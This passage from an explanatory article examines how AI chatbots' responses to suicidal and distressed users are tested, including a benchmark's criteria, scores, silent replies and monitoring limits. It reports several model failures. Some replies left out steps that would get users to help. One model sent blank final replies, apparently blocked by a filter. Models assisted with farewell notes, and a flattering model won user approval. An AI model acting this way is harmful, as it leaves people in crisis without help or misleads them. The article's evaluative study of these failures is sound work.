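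Anthropic's closest equivalent tests use invented conversations. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6%, 98.7% and 99.3% of requests with clear risk. Those figures cover single requests, and a model can do much worse over several turns, as Fable 5 later did. In September 2026, Anthropic described mixed results for Fable 5.1, which gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer version on 9 November.

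A reader can't rank the two companies from these figures, because the companies chose different conversations and each used its own definition of an acceptable reply. Comparing them requires running both companies' models on the same test.

### The crisis study reported by TIME

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article of 9 October 2026, reported new research which found that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help. The description matches *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study by the data company Scale AI that tested 25 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

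Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 English conversations about suicide and self-harm. The conversations cover 23 situations, such as planning, psychosis and the period after an attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others.

Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. A language model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 more. A model's score is the share of the total weight it earns:

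score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

If a conversation has criteria weighted 20, 12 and 8, a reply that meets only the first two scores 32/40, or 80%. Three language models judge each criterion, and the majority decides.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, at 41.2%. The criteria fall into seven groups. The models did much better at avoiding bad behaviour than at taking action.

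| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row matters least because the program that drafted the criteria put a disclaimer in every list, and clinicians then gave disclaimers only about 5% of the total weight.

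### What the 35% gap contains

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis (12,824 of 36,337), it then missed at least one of the actions that the clinicians had specified for getting the user to help. Across Muse Spark 1.2 and its rivals, this rate ranged from 15.9% for the strongest model to 69.6% for the weakest. The 35.3% figure, which attracted attention, leaves out about a third of the conversations to which it could have applied, because the model hadn't fully recognised the crisis in them.

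Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the gap conversations at random and found that the model had usually given incomplete or generic guidance. In 77%, it named a crisis line or emergency service. In 18%, the final reply offered no route to human help, and in 5.5% no reply did. Because the gap conversations make up 35.3% of recognised crises, about 6% of recognised crises ended in a reply with no route to human help, and in about 2% no reply offered one. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly describes the gap conversations as cases where the model recognised that a user was suicidal and didn't direct them to a hotline.

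Even 2% is serious when the user may be about to die. But most of these replies already had a hotline number, and they more often lacked a step suited to the particular person. A deployer who believed the headline would add a hotline number to every reply, which wouldn't fix this more common problem.

The models may have left out those steps deliberately. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own failed replies alongside replies that met the missed criterion. Of the lost weight, 85% involved criteria the model could apply correctly when told about them but didn't treat as making the better reply. On referrals to help, the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving the step out in 39.4% of cases. Some of these omissions could be right, since people who have already rejected a hotline may not want to hear about it again. The study can't determine whether the criteria or the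 models' own judgments are better for the user.

Long replies had an advantage because they can satisfy more criteria, though someone in a crisis may not read a long reply in full. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, against 320 across all the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh.

### Scripted users and silent replies

*DistressBench* has the same weakness as a replay because the user's messages are fixed in advance, even though the tested model writes every reply. Reviewers checked that the scripts stayed plausible with new replies, and a script of only three messages has fewer chances to stop fitting the conversation. But if the first reply gives a crisis number, the user still can't come back and say that nobody answered.

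Scoring only the final reply also makes the test harder. In 21% of the gap conversations with several turns, the model had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. These count as failures, although a real person would still have the earlier offer on the screen.

Conversations with several turns scored 68.5% on average, compared with 74.2% for single messages. Voss takes this as evidence that models do worse the longer a conversation runs. Rein and colleagues do not draw that conclusion, because the longer conversations may be harder or have more demanding criteria. They tried to measure decline turn by turn but abandoned the attempt. When clinicians judged whether each reply was safe, their kappa was about 0.03, almost no better than chance. On the same conversations, kappa reached 0.64 when clinicians judged the final reply against specific criteria. A deployer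 who wants clinicians to agree would therefore do better to ask whether a reply names a suitable service, for example, than whether it is safe.

The study also found that Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, a failure that is easy to mistake for caution. This happened in 34.2% of attempts in which the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. The pattern suggests a filter that responds more to hostile language than to danger. Claude Sonnet 5 answered all the affected conversations through the same connection. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's classifier or the service they used to reach the model had blocked the replies, and users of the consumer app may not encounter the problem.

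The blanks also distorted the comparison between versions. Fable 5.1 scored higher than Fable 5 overall, 71.6% to 69.4%, because it left fewer people without an answer. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored lower, 72.6% to 74.9%.

### Staged releases and comparison groups

A live trial avoids the problem of scripted users because real users respond to the replies they receive. The deployer randomly assigns some users to the new version, leaves the others on the old one and compares the results. It should assign versions by user rather than by message, so that each person deals with the same version throughout.

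Companies often release models in stages without making such a comparison. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, then to paying ChatGPT users within days. A gradual release limits the damage from an unexpected fault. But the early organisations probably use a model differently from someone who is lonely at midnight, so comparing them with everyone else would not separate the model's effect from the differences between users.

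A proper trial needs many users when the state being tested is rare. Suppose 0.15% of users talk about suicidal plans in a given week, and the old version answers 10% of them badly and the new version 5%. With 100,000 users in each group, only about 150 people per group would have such a conversation. Roughly 15 of them would get a bad reply from the old version and 8 from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. An 80% probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 290,000 users in each group, which ChatGPT has but the shop doesn't.

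Angry customers are common enough for the shop to run a useful trial of its assistant's manner. It could compare between versions how many customers had to write again about the same problem. The outcome it measures matters as much as the size of the trial, as OpenAI found when users in its trial of GPT-4o approved of a flattering model.

If a company already has good reason to think one version is more dangerous for people in crisis, it would also be unethical to keep half of them on that version for a cleaner comparison.

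### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers all users and continues for as long as the product is in use. OpenAI says in its card for Astra that it keeps monitoring its benchmark categories after launch and adjusts safeguards as needed. The earlier estimates of a 65% to 80% fall in poor replies came from monitoring live traffic.

Such an estimate depends on which conversations the detector finds. Suppose users state their distress openly in 100 conversations and only hint at it in another 100. The old model fails in 40 of each. The new model fails in 10 of the open conversations and 40 of the veiled ones, so total failures drop from 80 to 50, or by 38%. Now suppose the detector finds 90% of the open conversations and 10% of the veiled ones. It finds 40 failures under the old model (36 + 4) and 13 under the new one (9 + 4), an apparent drop of 68%.

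A deployer can reduce this problem by having people read a random sample of the conversations the detector didn't flag. If a state is very rare, a random sample would contain almost no relevant cases, so the deployer should oversample conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold.

Monitoring also lacks a comparison group. If bad replies become less common after an update, the cause could be the update, another safeguard introduced in the same month, or a change in who uses the product.

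### Consent and privacy

Brooks agreed to let Adler read his transcripts, but many of the people whose conversations would be most informative can't or wouldn't agree. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. People who hide something from everyone they know are unlikely to donate those conversations to researchers, so collections of donated transcripts will tend to miss them.

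Tests drawn from live traffic can include such people, but they may not expect strangers to study what they wrote. Removing names protects them only partly, because a detailed account of a divorce or an illness can identify someone by itself. It may also describe relatives who never used the product. Rewriting the conversation protects people better but loses the exact wording that made it realistic.

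*DistressBench* avoids the difficulty by using no real conversations or patient records. Scale AI told its contributors not to reproduce identifiable details from their own cases, so the experts had to imagine how distressed users write. *DistressBench* does not claim that its scores predict what happens to real people.

### The missing outcomes

None of the tests above tracked whether users got better or worse. A referral counts as a success when the model writes it, even if the user never calls. Voss reports that Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a charity that supports people by text message, is unsure who follows through on such referrals and whether they work.

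SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) summarises an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine* of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The reviewers listed 22 types of harm but concluded that nobody yet knows how often some of them, including sycophancy, occur or how they affect users. Morrin et al. (2026) argue that the risk develops over time and that benchmarks should connect to health outcomes.

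Chat logs alone can't show what happens to people after a conversation. When someone stops writing, the log looks the same whether she has found help, lost interest or come to harm. To find out, researchers would need to ask consenting users about their sleep, relationships and contact with doctors over several months, and compare people who had different versions of the assistant. The worst outcomes are so rare that even a large study would probably have to rely on milder ones, such as whether people contacted a service after the assistant suggested it.

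### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't recalculate OpenAI's production scores because the addendum contains no test conversations. OpenAI also decides which results to publish, and Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. The 0.273 is partly an exception, since it is an embarrassing score for a model the public had been using, though OpenAI published it together with the improvement.

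*DistressBench* is much more open. Scale AI is releasing 359 of the benchmark's 718 conversations, along with their criteria, the models' replies, each judge's decisions and the scoring code. Others can dispute a particular criterion and recompute the scores for that half. Scale AI is keeping the other half private so that companies can't train on it, but will use it to score new models on request.

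Independent groups can also test models with their own conversations. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations and found newer models far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. A test made up only of direct questions about suicide could easily miss this.

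Outsiders usually access models through the API, which may lack the consumer app's system prompt, classifiers and routers. Testing those requires using the product as a customer would. Chatterjee (2026) did this in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, which examined the feature that lets ChatGPT alert a person the user trusts. The feature was hard to find and could be challenging for someone in crisis to set up, problems that scoring the model's replies would not have revealed.
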